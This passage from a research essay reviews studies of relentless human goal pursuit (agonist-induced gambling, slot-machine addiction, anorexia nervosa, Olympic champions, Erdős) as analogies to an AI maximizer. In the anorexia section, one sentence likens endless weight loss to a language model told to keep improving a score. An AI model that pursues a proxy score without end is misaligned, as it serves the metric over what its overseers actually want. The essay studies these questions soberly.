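These interviews captured one moment, so they missed anyone whose disorder had ended or had yet to begin. For *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (2018), Corvol, Artaud and colleagues interviewed 411 French patients annually for an average of 3.3 years. Among the 306 who had no disorder at the start, they estimated that 46% would develop one within five years. The estimate was about 52% for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had, though the second group was so small that its true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 30%. Higher average agonist doses and longer treatment each raised the risk independently, while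 levodopa showed no strong association.

Rates of impulse control disorders differ a great deal between places. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found them in only 9 of 217 patients in Shanghai. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that about 45% of patients reported at least one impulse control behaviour. Surveys that count milder behaviour produce higher figures, and doses and opportunities to gamble or shop also vary. The absolute rates are therefore less informative than the gap between people who take dopamine agonists and people who don't, which studies have found repeatedly.

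### What happens when the drug stops

Corvol and colleagues found that patients' disorders gradually disappeared after they stopped taking agonists. In an earlier analysis of the same patients, *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) reported that the disorders remained common even among those who had cut their daily dose by more than half. Only patients who had stopped completely no longer differed significantly from those who had never taken an agonist. This agrees with the slot-machine example, but doctors often cut the dose because a patient already has a disorder, which alone would keep the rate high in that group. The same bias applies to patients who stopped, which makes their recovery more convincing.

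Stopping a dopamine agonist can be hard because of withdrawal. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Reducing Dosage of Parkinson's Drugs Can Cause Symptoms* (2010) describes Melissa Nirenberg and Christina Rabinak's review of the records of 93 patients, 26 of whom had reduced an agonist. Five developed withdrawal symptoms like those of cocaine users, including panic attacks, depression, pain and craving for the drug. Levodopa, antidepressants and tranquillizers did not help, and only raising the dose again brought relief. Three of the five could not stop taking the drug and continued to live with their compulsions. All five had an impulse control disorder, but the link between withdrawal and compulsion may not hold generally. Paolo, Pau and colleagues found withdrawal in ten of 111 patients who reduced or stopped an agonist, and six of the ten had no history of such a disorder. Those ten had been taking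 more than twice the dose of the others.

Some patients resist giving up the drug, but this doesn't prove that they want to keep gambling, because the drug also helps them move. Others don't tell their doctors about their gambling. Nirenberg suggests that they may be embarrassed or in denial, or may not realize that a pill for stiffness could make them gamble. She advises patients to ask relatives to watch for changes. When patients deliberately hide their gambling, it suggests that they still care about their marriages and reputations.

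### Why most patients are unaffected, and why only some rewards take over

At any one time, more than 80% of the agonist users in Weintraub's 2010 study had no impulse control disorder, so the drug alone isn't enough to cause one. The team found higher rates among patients who were younger, unmarried or smokers, lived in the United States, or had relatives with gambling problems. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* also lists depression, alcohol use and certain personality traits. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with compulsive behaviours were more likely to have had such a disorder before or to have been impulsive before they fell ill. The agonist may therefore often amplify a tendency the person already had.

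An impulsive personality does not seem to be required, however. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, excluded patients with previously known disorders and concluded that impulsivity makes a disorder more severe but does not cause it. Studies also disagree on whether men are at greater risk. *Dopamine genetic risk score predicts impulse control behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* reported that men taking agonists had about twice the odds of compulsive behaviour that women had, but Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found no effect of sex among 470 patients in Luxembourg. The genetic study also associated a low score on a set of dopamine genes with odds 18 times as high. That estimate is very imprecise, since the true figure could be close to 1 or nearly 300, and no one can yet predict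 reliably which patients will start to gamble.

The drug also usually attaches people to particular goals, namely food, sex, shopping and gambling. Most people already find these rewarding, and the reward comes within seconds or minutes. If an agonist strengthens whatever action came just before a reward, it should favour activities with many quick rewards over projects that take years. This is only a plausible inference, because the large studies counted behaviours and did not test why patients adopted them.

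The list of targets also depends partly on what doctors ask about. Weintraub's interviewers asked about four behaviours, all likely to cause trouble at home. In *Uric Acid and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, a study of 172 patients, gambling affected 5%, while 18% had an excessive hobby and 21% engaged in punding, the purposeless repetition of acts such as sorting or rearranging objects. Doctors might never hear about a patient who became devoted to a worthwhile cause. Still, punding shows that an activity can take over without any obvious reward, which is hard to explain by quick rewards alone.

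### Gamblers who took no drug

People can also gamble this way without taking a dopamine agonist. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among slot-machine and video-poker players in Las Vegas. Mollie, a hotel worker, spent entire paychecks in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to play. She told Schüll that she played not to win but "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters." Sharon, a card dealer, valued knowing that each coin would buy another hand, whatever the cards were.

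Schüll interviewed hundreds of gambling addicts and game designers, and reports in her 2013 article that the vast majority of the addicts had no illusions about winning big. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* describes one player who was irritated when she won because she had to wait while the machine added up the jackpot. If the goal is time at the machine, money is an instrumental goal and putting every win back into the game makes sense, though someone who judged these players by their winnings would think them hopeless at pursuing their goal. Schüll considers it a mistake to slow the machines down, since the players might sit there longer for the same money.

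Slot machines do part of what the drug does. A game takes three or four seconds, so a player can go through hundreds of rewards and disappointments in an hour. Modern machines let people bet on many lines at once, and they play the sounds and lights of a win even when the player gets back less than the stake. Schüll cites work by Kevin Harrigan and Mark Dixon suggesting that gamblers' brains do not distinguish these false wins from real ones. A dopamine agonist may mask the signal that a bet has gone badly, and a false win may prevent that signal from arising.

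Schüll talked mostly to people who already felt that gambling had ruined their lives, and they may have understated how much they once hoped to win. Most players do not become addicted. Around 1 to 2% of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling at any given time, although Schüll cites estimates that problem gamblers account for 30 to 60% of gambling revenue. Psychiatrist Robert Breen found that regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. This suggests that the speed of the game matters as well as the player's character.

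### Applying the five tests

In severe cases, people put gambling ahead of goals they would normally protect. *Trait Impulsivity as a Feature of Parkinson's Disease Treatment and Progression* notes that patients with these disorders report debts, broken marriages and lost jobs. Mollie, one of Schüll's players, gave up money meant to protect her family after her death. But most agonist users keep their other goals, and even severe compulsions compete with shame. Schüll's players meet the second test especially clearly, because a win prolongs the session without satisfying them, and they stop when the money runs out. In patients on agonists, the compulsion lasts as long as they take the drug, and longer treatment raises the risk of developing one. Researchers have not measured whether a win or a purchase reduces a patient's desire for another.

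Neither group plans far ahead. A player who spends a whole paycheck in two days uses up what they could have gambled with later, as Dave did when he emptied his family's house. Patients can hide their losses for a long time, but this protects a marriage as well as the gambling. Schüll reproduces the American diagnostic manual's ten signs of pathological gambling, which included committing fraud or theft to pay for gambling. A diagnosis required only five signs, so a person could qualify without breaking the law.

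The patients fail the fifth test. Unlike the soldiers who came home from Vietnam, they usually lose the compulsion after stopping the drug, without moving house or finding new friends, because only the drug's effect on their brains has changed. Recovery is gradual, and the few who cannot bear withdrawal may never recover. Mollie was not taking a prescribed drug that she could stop. She lived in a city with video poker in its supermarkets and petrol stations, and the casinos rewarded her frequent play with free hotel rooms.

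## Anorexia nervosa

People with anorexia nervosa pursue something they can measure on a bathroom scale, unlike Schüll's gamblers, who wanted a state of mind that nobody can measure. They restrict their food until they are dangerously thin, fear gaining weight, and think about their bodies for much of the day. *Neurobiological model of the persistence of anorexia nervosa* (Steinglass and Walsh, 2016) reports that the illness affects about 1% of women and that most patients first see a doctor between the ages of 14 and 18. Men develop it less often.

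Unlike the many drug users who want to be free of the drug, many people with anorexia want to keep losing weight, and they resist anyone who tries to stop them. In *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion*, the philosopher Charland quotes a patient who called losing weight "the most important thing in my life at the time." His quotations come largely from the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan's interviews with young patients, some of whom told her that being thin had mattered more to them than staying alive. Restricting food also takes constant effort, because the person has to refuse to eat several times a day, often while hiding this from family.

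However, few patients endorse the goal wholeheartedly. "I want anorexia but I know in my HEAD that I shouldn't," one said. Another said the illness had captured her. Patients who seek treatment often find that they still can't eat normally, so anorexia differs from addiction in degree.

### A target that moves when reached

Patients with anorexia nervosa often tell clinicians that when they reached their target weight, they set a lower one instead of stopping, then reached that and set another. Most of this evidence comes from patients' memories, so it is unclear how regularly this happens. But the pattern makes sense if patients find losing weight more rewarding than being at the target weight.

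Let w(0) be her weight at the start and w(n) her weight on day n. Suppose each day's reward is the weight lost since the day before, and a gain hurts as much as an equal fall pleases. Over n days the rewards add up to

w(0) − w(n),

because all the weights in between cancel out. Staying at the target earns nothing further, and the total grows only while her weight keeps falling. If she were rewarded for being at or below a fixed weight, she could stop there. A target of "lower than last time" has no end, whether a dieter pursues it or a language model told to keep improving a score.

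Steinglass and Walsh list several such rewards, including the pleasure of losing weight, compliments, and pride in meeting a difficult challenge. Losing weight also becomes harder over time, because a lighter person needs less energy and so loses less on the same diet. *The Starvation Symptom Inventory* describes a theory that patients interpret hunger and slowing weight loss as signs of how well they control their eating. Under this theory, they see a slowdown as failure and respond with a stricter diet.

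Clinics can make weight matter even more to patients. According to *Reading Disorders*, an article on writing about anorexia, services treat weight as the main measure of severity, so patients often have to lose more weight to qualify for care. The anthropologist Helen Gremillion argued that weighing patients every day to the nearest 100 grams could prolong the illness.

Not everyone with anorexia is pursuing a number on a scale, however. *A Case Study of Anorexia Nervosa Driven by Religious Sacrifice* (Davis and Nguyen, 2014) describes an elderly woman who recalled starting to restrict her food at 13, while studying to be a nun in a convent without mirrors. She hoped to come closer to God and become a saint. She was remembering events from decades earlier, but her account suggests that the same behaviour can serve very different goals.

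### How often people die of it

The best recent estimate of mortality comes from *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which combined studies of about 30,000 patients. Patients died about five times as often as people of the same age and sex in the general population, with a plausible range for this average of 3.5 to 7.4 times. Young people rarely die, so the absolute risk is lower than the ratio may suggest. An earlier analysis cited in the paper estimated about five deaths a year per 1,000 patients, which implies that about 5% would die over ten years.

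The results of individual studies differ widely. At a French hospital unit whose patients were severely underweight, the death rate was almost 16 times the expected rate. Among all 208 residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who first sought care for anorexia between 1935 and 1989, it was slightly below the expected rate. Studies of clinic patients averaged 6.1 times the expected rate and studies of whole populations 2.6 times, but only four studies were of whole populations and the difference could be chance. Lai and colleagues left out studies in which nobody died, which may have raised the average. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, an English study of general-practice records, found a death rate about 3.5 times that of other people.

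Suicide accounted for about a fifth of the deaths and heart problems for another fifth, though the heart figure is based on only 14 deaths. Because patients who kill themselves are not pursuing a lower weight, the death rate overstates how often patients put that goal ahead of survival.

### Anorexia as a passion

Charland and three psychiatrists, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and Tan, proposed in 2013 that anorexia is a passion in the sense used by the French psychologist Théodule Ribot a century earlier. Unlike an emotion such as anger, which usually passes quickly, a passion lasts for months or years and organizes a person's feelings and activities around a fixed idea. Ribot's examples included jealousy, ambition and collecting.

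If the account is right, the goal overrides the person's other values and also changes how those values feel. Charland quotes a writer on a website who enjoyed hunger and was disgusted by her own normal weight. A patient's reasoning can still work well. Another patient explained that if you think you need to lose weight, the next logical step is to work out how, which leads to eating less or exercising more. Charland concludes that therapy aimed at correcting a patient's thoughts has limits, and that some patients may be unable to make a sound decision to refuse treatment.

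The account captures what patients say about themselves better than it explains why they fell ill. Tan's group of patients was small, and patients describing their illness may adopt their doctors' language. Charland also says a passion can be valuable when it leads to creative work, so having one does not by itself make a person ill. In the title of his published reply, the psychiatrist George Szmukler asks whether anorexia is a "passion" or an "addiction". In 1984 he and Digby Tantam had argued that patients become dependent on starvation.

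### Starved volunteers and running rats

Another view is that hunger itself narrows a person's focus, whatever they originally wanted. The main evidence comes from the Minnesota starvation study, which the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues ran in 1944 and 1945. They cut the food of 36 healthy young male volunteers for 24 weeks, and the men lost about a quarter of their weight. The men became preoccupied with food, ate in ritualistic ways, and collected cookbooks and recipes. They also withdrew from company, lost interest in sex and had trouble concentrating. *Verifying Feighner's Hypothesis; Anorexia Nervosa Is Not a Psychiatric Disorder* quotes one participant who had not expected "the total occupation with the idea of food."

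These men had no history of eating disorders, and their symptoms disappeared when they ate normally again. Many researchers now attribute much of what they once considered typical of anorexia to starvation. In the earlier example, starvation may make Ana stop valuing time with her friends, so that little competes with whatever she already cares about. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski uses the term "motivational imbalance" for a state in which one need crowds out the rest.

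But the men were obsessed with getting food. They didn't come to want to be thin, and they lost weight only because the experimenters restricted their diet. They also became impulsive. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* describes them going on spending sprees and endangering themselves. People with anorexia, by contrast, tend to be more patient than others when choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Starvation may narrow a person's concerns, but something else must explain why people with anorexia focus on thinness.

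Rats can also starve themselves, presumably without any idea of an ideal body. In activity-based anorexia experiments, rats have a running wheel and limited access to food. In a typical modern schedule, described in *Rapid, automated, and experimenter-free touchscreen testing*, rats have a week to get used to the wheel. They then get food for only 90 minutes a day but can use the wheel at all times. The rats run more and eat too little to make up for it. The experimenters stop after ten days, or sooner if a rat falls below 80% of its starting weight, since many rats would otherwise die.

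Rats develop activity-based anorexia only when they have both a running wheel and a short mealtime. According to *Activity-based anorexia animal model*, rats with a wheel and unlimited food run a great deal but eat more to compensate. Rats with a short mealtime and no wheel don't develop the condition either. Some rats resist it even under both conditions, as *Toward a Genetic Signature of Resistance to Activity-Based Anorexia* notes.

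One explanation is that hungry animals run because in the wild they would search for food. Another is that running keeps a starving animal warm, and Emilio Gutiérrez and colleagues (2008) found that warming the room reversed the weight loss. Either way, the combination of food restriction and exercise can sustain itself without any belief about weight, which may help explain why many patients exercise compulsively. But the experimenters limit the rats' mealtimes, whereas patients restrict their own food when plenty is available. The experiment is therefore a better model of how the illness continues than of how it starts.

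### Choosing food in a brain scanner

If starvation were the whole explanation, patients should choose food normally after regaining weight. Researchers at Columbia University have tested this with a food-choice task. Patients rate about 75 foods for healthiness and taste. The researchers pick one food that the patient rated neutral on both, and she chooses between it and each of the others. Afterwards they serve her one of her choices at random as a snack, so she has a reason to choose honestly.

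Foerde, Steinglass and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Mechanisms Supporting Maladaptive Food Choices in Anorexia Nervosa*, gave the task to 21 women with anorexia and 21 healthy women in a brain scanner. As expected, the patients chose high-fat foods less often. Their choices correlated with activity in the dorsal striatum, a deep brain region associated with habits, while the healthy women's choices did not. The fewer high-fat foods a woman chose, the fewer calories she ate in a laboratory meal the next day (a correlation of 0.61). Activity in circuits linking the striatum to the front of the brain also predicted how much patients ate. Shohamy, one of the researchers, told Columbia News that they did not know what caused the link.

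Steinglass and Walsh conclude that food restriction starts as a way of getting rewards and becomes a habit triggered by cues such as the start of a meal. A person acting from habit continues even when she no longer wants the result, like the rats that kept choosing saccharin after they had drunk their fill. This would explain why patients who want to recover still struggle to eat. But nobody has shown that patients' food choices pass this test of habit, and Steinglass and Walsh say that the scanning study was not definitive. The striatum is involved in many kinds of choices, so its activity alone can't show that a choice is habitual.

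The patients also rated unhealthy foods as less tasty than healthy women did, so they had fewer temptations to resist. When they were tempted, they resisted more often.

In the follow-up study *Changes in brain and behavior during food-based decision-making*, Foerde, Walsh and colleagues (2021) scanned 24 patients when they were admitted to hospital and again about two months later, when they had reached a normal weight. Their mood and other symptoms had improved, but they chose high-fat foods no more often than before. Activity in their caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, differed from that of healthy women only at the first scan, but the study was too small to show that treatment had changed it. The patients whose caudate activity fell most did tend to choose more high-fat foods.

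Foerde, Daw and colleagues, in *Deficient Goal-Directed Control in a Population Characterized by Extreme Goal Pursuit*, tested whether patients plan more carefully than other people in tasks unrelated to their illness. Players chose between two spaceships, each of which usually flew to one planet and occasionally to the other, and then looked for treasure there. If the blue ship makes a rare trip to the red planet and the player finds treasure, a player who repeats what worked picks the blue ship again, while one who uses her knowledge of the routes picks the green ship, which usually goes to the red planet.

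The 41 patients used the routes less than 53 healthy women did, whether they played for money or food and whether they were underweight or had regained weight. So a person can pursue one goal relentlessly without being an unusually good planner. But the result is fragile, because a simpler analysis of the same choices showed no clear difference after adjusting for age and IQ.

Newer work fits the idea that people with anorexia make decisions in an ordinary way but have unusual values. In *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice*, Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2026) had patients and healthy women choose between pairs of foods and judge whether a cloud of dots contained more blue or yellow. They fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold. Patients appeared to decide in the same way as healthy women in both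 tasks. When choosing food, both groups used the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but patients also used the striatum. The researchers suggest that patients use different information in the same decision process. Because of the pandemic, the study had about 30 women in each group instead of the planned 45, so it may have missed small differences.

*From Desire to Dread* argues that fear of gaining weight largely determines what patients eat. On that account, a patient is trying to escape weight gain as much as to achieve a goal, and she may never feel safe from it.

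### Recovery and treatment

Adolescents do much better than adults. Steinglass and Walsh report that about 75% of adolescents in treatment studies had partly or fully recovered after a year, while up to half of adults return to hospital within a year of leaving. No drug had proved effective when they wrote. Recovery can also take many years. Kamryn Eddy and colleagues (2017) followed women who had sought treatment in the Boston area and found that 31% of those with anorexia had recovered after about nine years and 63% after about 22.

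Hospital treatment reliably restores weight. Staff supervise meals and reward eating with privileges, and patients eat the large meals they need. Once the supervision and privileges end, many eat too little again. Similarly, vouchers kept some cocaine users abstinent while the payments lasted. Patients who can choose a richer diet by the time they leave hospital tend to be doing better a year later, so food choice may be a better treatment target than weight alone.

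### How close this comes to a maximizer

Of the three illnesses described so far, anorexia most resembles the limitless pursuit of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a person really wants. A girl may start dieting to be admired or to feel in control, and judge her progress by the number on the scale. Later her friends are alarmed and she feels less in control than ever, but she keeps trying to lower the number. A heroin user gets the feeling he wants directly from the drug and has no such score to improve.

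People with anorexia nervosa put losing weight ahead of hunger, friendship and health, and some put it ahead of their fear of death. Reaching their goal doesn't satisfy them. But they can put hospital privileges ahead of losing weight for weeks at a time, and most survive and many eventually recover. Patients often keep trying to lose weight after they go home from hospital, whereas most of the soldiers who were addicted to heroin in Vietnam were no longer addicted after they returned home.

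Patients plan their days around food far more carefully than Dave planned his, but few seem to plan for the long run. Someone who wanted to be as thin as possible for as long as possible would avoid starving to death. There is little evidence about the means patients will use to pursue their goal. They are often secretive and deny their symptoms, but they have little reason to steal or seek power. Bostrom's point about gathering resources hardly applies to them, because eating less requires almost none.

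## Olympic champions and obsessive careers

Athletes who want an Olympic gold medal, like people with anorexia, pursue something they can measure, and they let it govern what they eat, when they sleep and whom they see. But almost everyone around the athletes approves. Governments pay them, coaches plan their days and crowds cheer when they succeed. Most are also healthy, so neither an illness nor a prescribed drug explains their behaviour.

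### Sixteen champions and sixteen who came close

UK Sport, the agency that funds British Olympic athletes, paid for an unusually detailed study of what separates champions from the athletes just below them. *Great British medalists* (Hardy, Barlow and colleagues, 2017) compares two groups of 16 retired British athletes. Those in the first had all been Olympic or world champions, and nearly all had won at least one more gold at a major championship. Those in the second, matched to the champions by sport, discipline, sex and era, had competed internationally with public funding but had never won either title.

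Interviewers spent almost four hours with each athlete, and also spoke to 28 of their coaches and 25 parents or other close relatives. Two researchers then scored each athlete on a range of traits, from 0 (definitely did not have it) to 4 (definitely did). Güllich, Hardy and colleagues (2019), in *Developmental Biographies of Olympic Super-Elite and Elite Athletes*, give the average scores:

| Trait or experience | Champions | Others |
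|---|---|---|
| Ruthlessness or selfishness in pursuit of success | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Sport mattered more than the rest of life | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Need to succeed | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Obsessiveness or perfectionism | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Serious negative event while growing up | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Ability to push themselves to the maximum | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both groups worked hard, but the champions cared less about everything else. Ruthlessness here meant caring more about sporting success than about being nice or liked. It did not mean cheating. Shane Murphy, a psychologist who studied American athletes in the 1980s, told the student newspaper PSU Vanguard that such people aren't horrible to their families but can't spare the time for much of normal life.

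The newspaper also quotes a British champion who turned down an invitation to play a game for fun. The champion said they might have loved it, "which is why I'm not doing it." This athlete avoided a pleasure that might have competed with the sport, and so kept the same final goal, as Bostrom would predict.

The finding about early hardship has weaker support than the one about obsessiveness. Eight of the champions had lost a parent or seen their parents separate, compared with four of the others, and this usually happened shortly before an important early success in sport. The researchers suggest that hardship may leave a child wanting the stability that sport can offer. But Collins, MacNamara and McCarthy (2016) interviewed 54 athletes from several European countries for *Super Champions, Champions, and Almosts* and found no evidence that major trauma was necessary for success. They compared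 the most successful athletes with less successful ones and with "almosts", who had excelled as juniors but not as adults. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to setbacks. The best reacted to an injury or to being dropped from a team with "almost fanatical" effort, while one of the almosts loved fighting but found training "just a chore."

The medallists study is small and retrospective. Güllich and colleagues compared 336 features of 32 people, so at the usual 5% threshold about 17 features would differ by chance alone. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 3.6 to 0.7, but bias could explain some of it. Rees, Woodman and colleagues (2025) report in *Career experiences of support from coaches* that the athletes knew which group they were in and that the researchers would compare their answers. The two researchers who gave the scores had studied the athletes' life stories,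 so they almost certainly knew who had won. Gold medallists can also admit to selfishness more comfortably, since it seems to have helped them win. But the champions did not score higher on pushing themselves to the maximum, which they should have done if hindsight had made them look more driven in every way.

### Would they die for a medal?

In the early 1980s the physician Robert Goldman asked 198 world-class athletes, mostly in power sports, whether they would take a hypothetical drug that would make them win every competition for five years and then kill them. In his book *Death in the Locker Room* (1984), he reported that 103 of them, or 52%, said they would. He repeated the question every two years until 1995, and about half said yes each time. Campaigners and journalists cited the result as proof that athletes would die to win.

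Goldman never said much about how he chose his athletes, and he asked them aloud, sometimes where others might overhear. He also had no comparison group. Connor and Mazanov (2009), in *Would you dope?*, put the question to 250 members of the Australian public by telephone, and only two accepted. Connor, Woolf and Mazanov, in *Would they dope?*, then asked 212 athletes at a track and field meeting in Canada about three versions of a drug that guaranteed an Olympic gold medal:

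| Drug offered | Athletes who would take it |
|---|---|
| Illegal but undetectable, kills in five years | 2 of 212 |
| Legal, kills in five years | 13 of 212 |
| Illegal but undetectable, no mention of death | 25 of 212 |

An athlete who wanted the medal above all else would have accepted all three offers, and none of the 212 did. The 13 who said they would take the legal, deadly drug all refused the illegal one that wouldn't kill them, so they were willing, at least in imagination, to give up their lives but not to break the rules.

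The two surveys differ in too many ways to show that athletes have changed. The Canadian athletes were 21 on average, and only a fifth had competed internationally. Goldman's athletes came from sports where drug use was common, at a time when testing was weak. Athletes today also know that doping is shameful, and the World Anti-Doping Agency paid for the new survey. Shame may have kept some from saying yes, though athletes who answered anonymously on a laptop said yes about as often as those who faced an interviewer.

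Woolf, Mazanov and Connor (2017), in *The Goldman Dilemma is dead*, explored why athletes refuse the drug. According to a summary by Adelphi University, athletes found it hard to believe that a pill could replace training, and felt that taking one would undermine their years of hard work. They wanted to win by their own effort, so a medal won with the drug would have lost much of its value to them.

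Answers also depend on the prize. Richardson, in *Dying to be successful?*, put versions of the dilemma to 366 cyclists who race online, and Tour Magazin's *E-Cycling doping study* (2026) reports that about a quarter would dope for a large cash prize. The share of people who say they would sacrifice everything can range from 1% to 52%, depending on who asks, who is asked and how. What athletes actually give up over many years is better evidence of single-mindedness than hypothetical answers, which commit them to nothing.

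### Harmonious and obsessive passion

A person can devote most of their time to one activity without being obsessed by it. The psychologist Robert Vallerand and his colleagues (2003) defined passion as a strong inclination toward an activity that people like, consider important and spend time on. People with a harmonious passion have chosen the activity freely and can stop doing it or fit it in with the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel compelled to pursue it, often because their self-esteem or acceptance by others depends on it, and the activity conflicts with their other goals.

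Vallerand's questionnaire measures harmonious and obsessive passion separately. People rate statements from 1 to 7, such as that the activity is in harmony with the other things they do, or that they have difficulty controlling the urge to do it. Someone can score high on both. The ratings depend on how well people know themselves, but in one of the original studies the scores predicted behaviour. Cyclists in Quebec completed the questionnaire, and those who were still riding months later, on winter ice and snow, had scored higher on obsessive passion than those who had stopped. Harmonious passion did not predict who would keep riding.

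Thomas Curran and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 94 studies. Harmonious passion was linked to enjoyment, absorption in the activity and better performance. Obsessive passion was linked to some of the same benefits, but also to anxiety, brooding and conflict between the activity and the rest of life. In Vallerand's research on basketball players, both kinds of passion predicted more deliberate practice, which predicted better play. Most such studies measure passion and its supposed effects at about the same time, so success may increase passion as well as result from it.

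Findings on athletes are mixed. *Capturing the holistic profile of high performance Olympic weightlifting development* found that both kinds of passion helped distinguish high performers from other lifters. But in *Applied Sport Science for Male Age-Grade Rugby Union in England*, coaches and directors at English rugby academies thought obsessive passion and perfectionism could harm young players' development. Both could be right, because coaches see the players who burn out, whereas a study of champions leaves them out.

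### Paul Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) wrote about 1,500 papers with some 500 co-authors, and probably came as close as anyone to living for mathematics alone. Most of the well-known stories about him come from Paul Hoffman's biography, *The Man Who Loved Only Numbers* (1998). Friends had been telling these stories for decades and may have embellished them.

Erdős never married, and for most of his adult life he had no home and no regular job. He travelled with a suitcase from one mathematician to the next, working with each host for a few days or weeks. Hoffman describes an eye operation for which the surgeon had to find a mathematician to talk to Erdős in the operating theatre. Erdős had the same everyday needs as anyone else but relied on other people to meet them. Colleagues fed him and washed his clothes, and the American mathematician Ronald Graham managed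 his money.

He did not give up everything, though. He was devoted to his mother, who began travelling with him in her eighties, and grieved for years after she died in 1971. He enjoyed the company of children and played table tennis and the board game Go. He gave money to students and beggars, and used most of a $50,000 prize to fund a scholarship in his parents' name. Some of his generosity served mathematics, such as the cash rewards he offered for solving problems, but much of it did not.

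By Hoffman's account, Erdős worked up to 19 hours a day after his mother's death and took 10 to 20 milligrams of Benzedrine or Ritalin, both stimulants, along with strong coffee and caffeine tablets. In 1979 Graham, worried about him, bet him $500 that he couldn't stop taking the stimulants for a month. Erdős stopped, collected the money, and complained that he had got no work done. He said he used to look at a blank sheet of paper and be full of ideas, but now saw only a blank sheet of paper. He told Graham that he had set mathematics back by a month, and then went back to taking the stimulants.

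Dave wanted heroin for its own sake, but Erdős took his drug mainly to work, so it was an instrumental goal. The bet shows that he could stop for a month when he had a reason to, like Hart's volunteers who turned down methamphetamine for $20, but not that he could have stopped for good. It is also evidence that he wasn't a mathematics maximizer. If the pills were as useful as he claimed, he gave up a month of mathematics to win $500 and prove a point to a friend. He may not have foreseen losing that work when he took the bet, but he didn't call it off once the ideas stopped coming.

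He had been travelling and publishing constantly for more than 30 years before his mother died and he began taking amphetamines, so the drugs don't explain his devotion, although they raise dopamine as cocaine does. They may have helped him keep up the pace into old age, when most mathematicians slow down. His mother's death had also removed the person who competed most successfully with mathematics for his attention.

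### What competition selects and what training adds

Champions may be unusually single-minded because training made them so, or because less single-minded athletes dropped out along the way. Selection can produce a large effect without changing anyone. Suppose 1 in 100 young swimmers cares about little except winning, and that a million swimmers go through ten rounds of selection. A single-minded swimmer has a 60% chance of surviving each round, and any other swimmer has a 40% chance. The number left at the end is

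- 10,000 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 60 single-minded swimmers, and
- 990,000 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 104 others.

Single-minded swimmers make up 37% of the finalists, up from 1% at the start, though no swimmer's character has changed. Someone who interviewed only the finalists might conclude that competitive swimming makes people obsessive.

The careers in the medallists study partly fit this picture. Up to early adulthood the two groups won about as often, and they had practised their main sport for similar numbers of hours by their first national championships (835 and 749 on average). After their first senior international championship, though, the future champions practised for another 6,800 hours over 6.6 years before winning their first gold, while the others reached their peak after 2,400 hours and 2.1 years. Thirteen champions, compared with three of the others, had a severe setback after performing near their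 best and came back from it. Anyone who quits after a setback can't go on to win several gold medals, so the researchers' definition of a champion guaranteed some of this persistence.

Experience also changes people. All 32 athletes described a turning point in adulthood, which usually left the champions more determined but had less of this effect on the others. Collins and colleagues conclude that what athletes bring to a challenge matters more than the challenge itself, and they believe coaches can teach the necessary skills. It is hard to separate the effects of a challenge from the qualities athletes bring to it. In English rugby, players who are young for their school year are less likely to get into an academy, but those who do are more likely to become senior professionals. The struggle may have toughened them, or the academies may have accepted only exceptional younger players.

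Researchers would have to measure young athletes' personalities before anyone knew who would win. In 2017 UK Sport and Bangor University began a four-year study that aimed to follow athletes as they developed. An earlier review, *The Great British Medalists Project*, rated the evidence that personality contributes to success at the highest level as moderate, and warned that using personality to select young athletes would be riskier than using it to help them develop. A talent scout who picked the most ruthless 14-year-olds might find that few of them became champions.

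### How close champions come to maximizing

Olympic champions do best on the test that Dave and the gamblers failed. They won their first gold about 21 years after taking up sport, and before a championship, many felt they had prepared for every possibility. Byrnes's caution about immediate rewards still applies, because athletes get medals, funding and praise along the way.

Their planning also depends on other people. By the final stage of their careers, 14 of the 16 champions said that a coach had protected them from overtraining, compared with three of the others. One said that his coach knew he would always err on the side of doing too much. Left to himself, he would have trained too much and been less likely to win.

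Winning doesn't seem to satisfy Olympic champions for long. After their first gold, the champions practised for another 6,700 hours on average and competed for about five more years. *The Dark Side of Top Level Sport*, a study of athletes' autobiographies, describes the lift from success as short-lived and the pain of failure as lasting. The cyclist Victoria Pendleton wrote that at the 2008 Olympics anything less than gold would have been a failure. But the study used books by athletes who had been depressed, and happier champions may enjoy their success for longer.

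When sport conflicts with parties, friendships or other work, most champions usually choose sport, but few would use whatever means it took to win. Some athletes do dope, and more may be willing to than the 25 who said they would take an undetectable illegal drug. But most of the Canadian athletes turned down even a drug with no stated risk, and the British champions were ruthless mainly in neglecting other people's wishes.

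Athletes keep pursuing their goal through injuries, defeats and changes of coach, but their bodies eventually force them to stop. The champions in the British study had all retired by the time they told their stories. Mathematicians face no such limit, and Erdős kept working through exile, the murder of much of his family in the Holocaust, and old age. He died of a heart attack at 83 while attending a mathematics conference in Warsaw.

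## Militants willing to die for a cause

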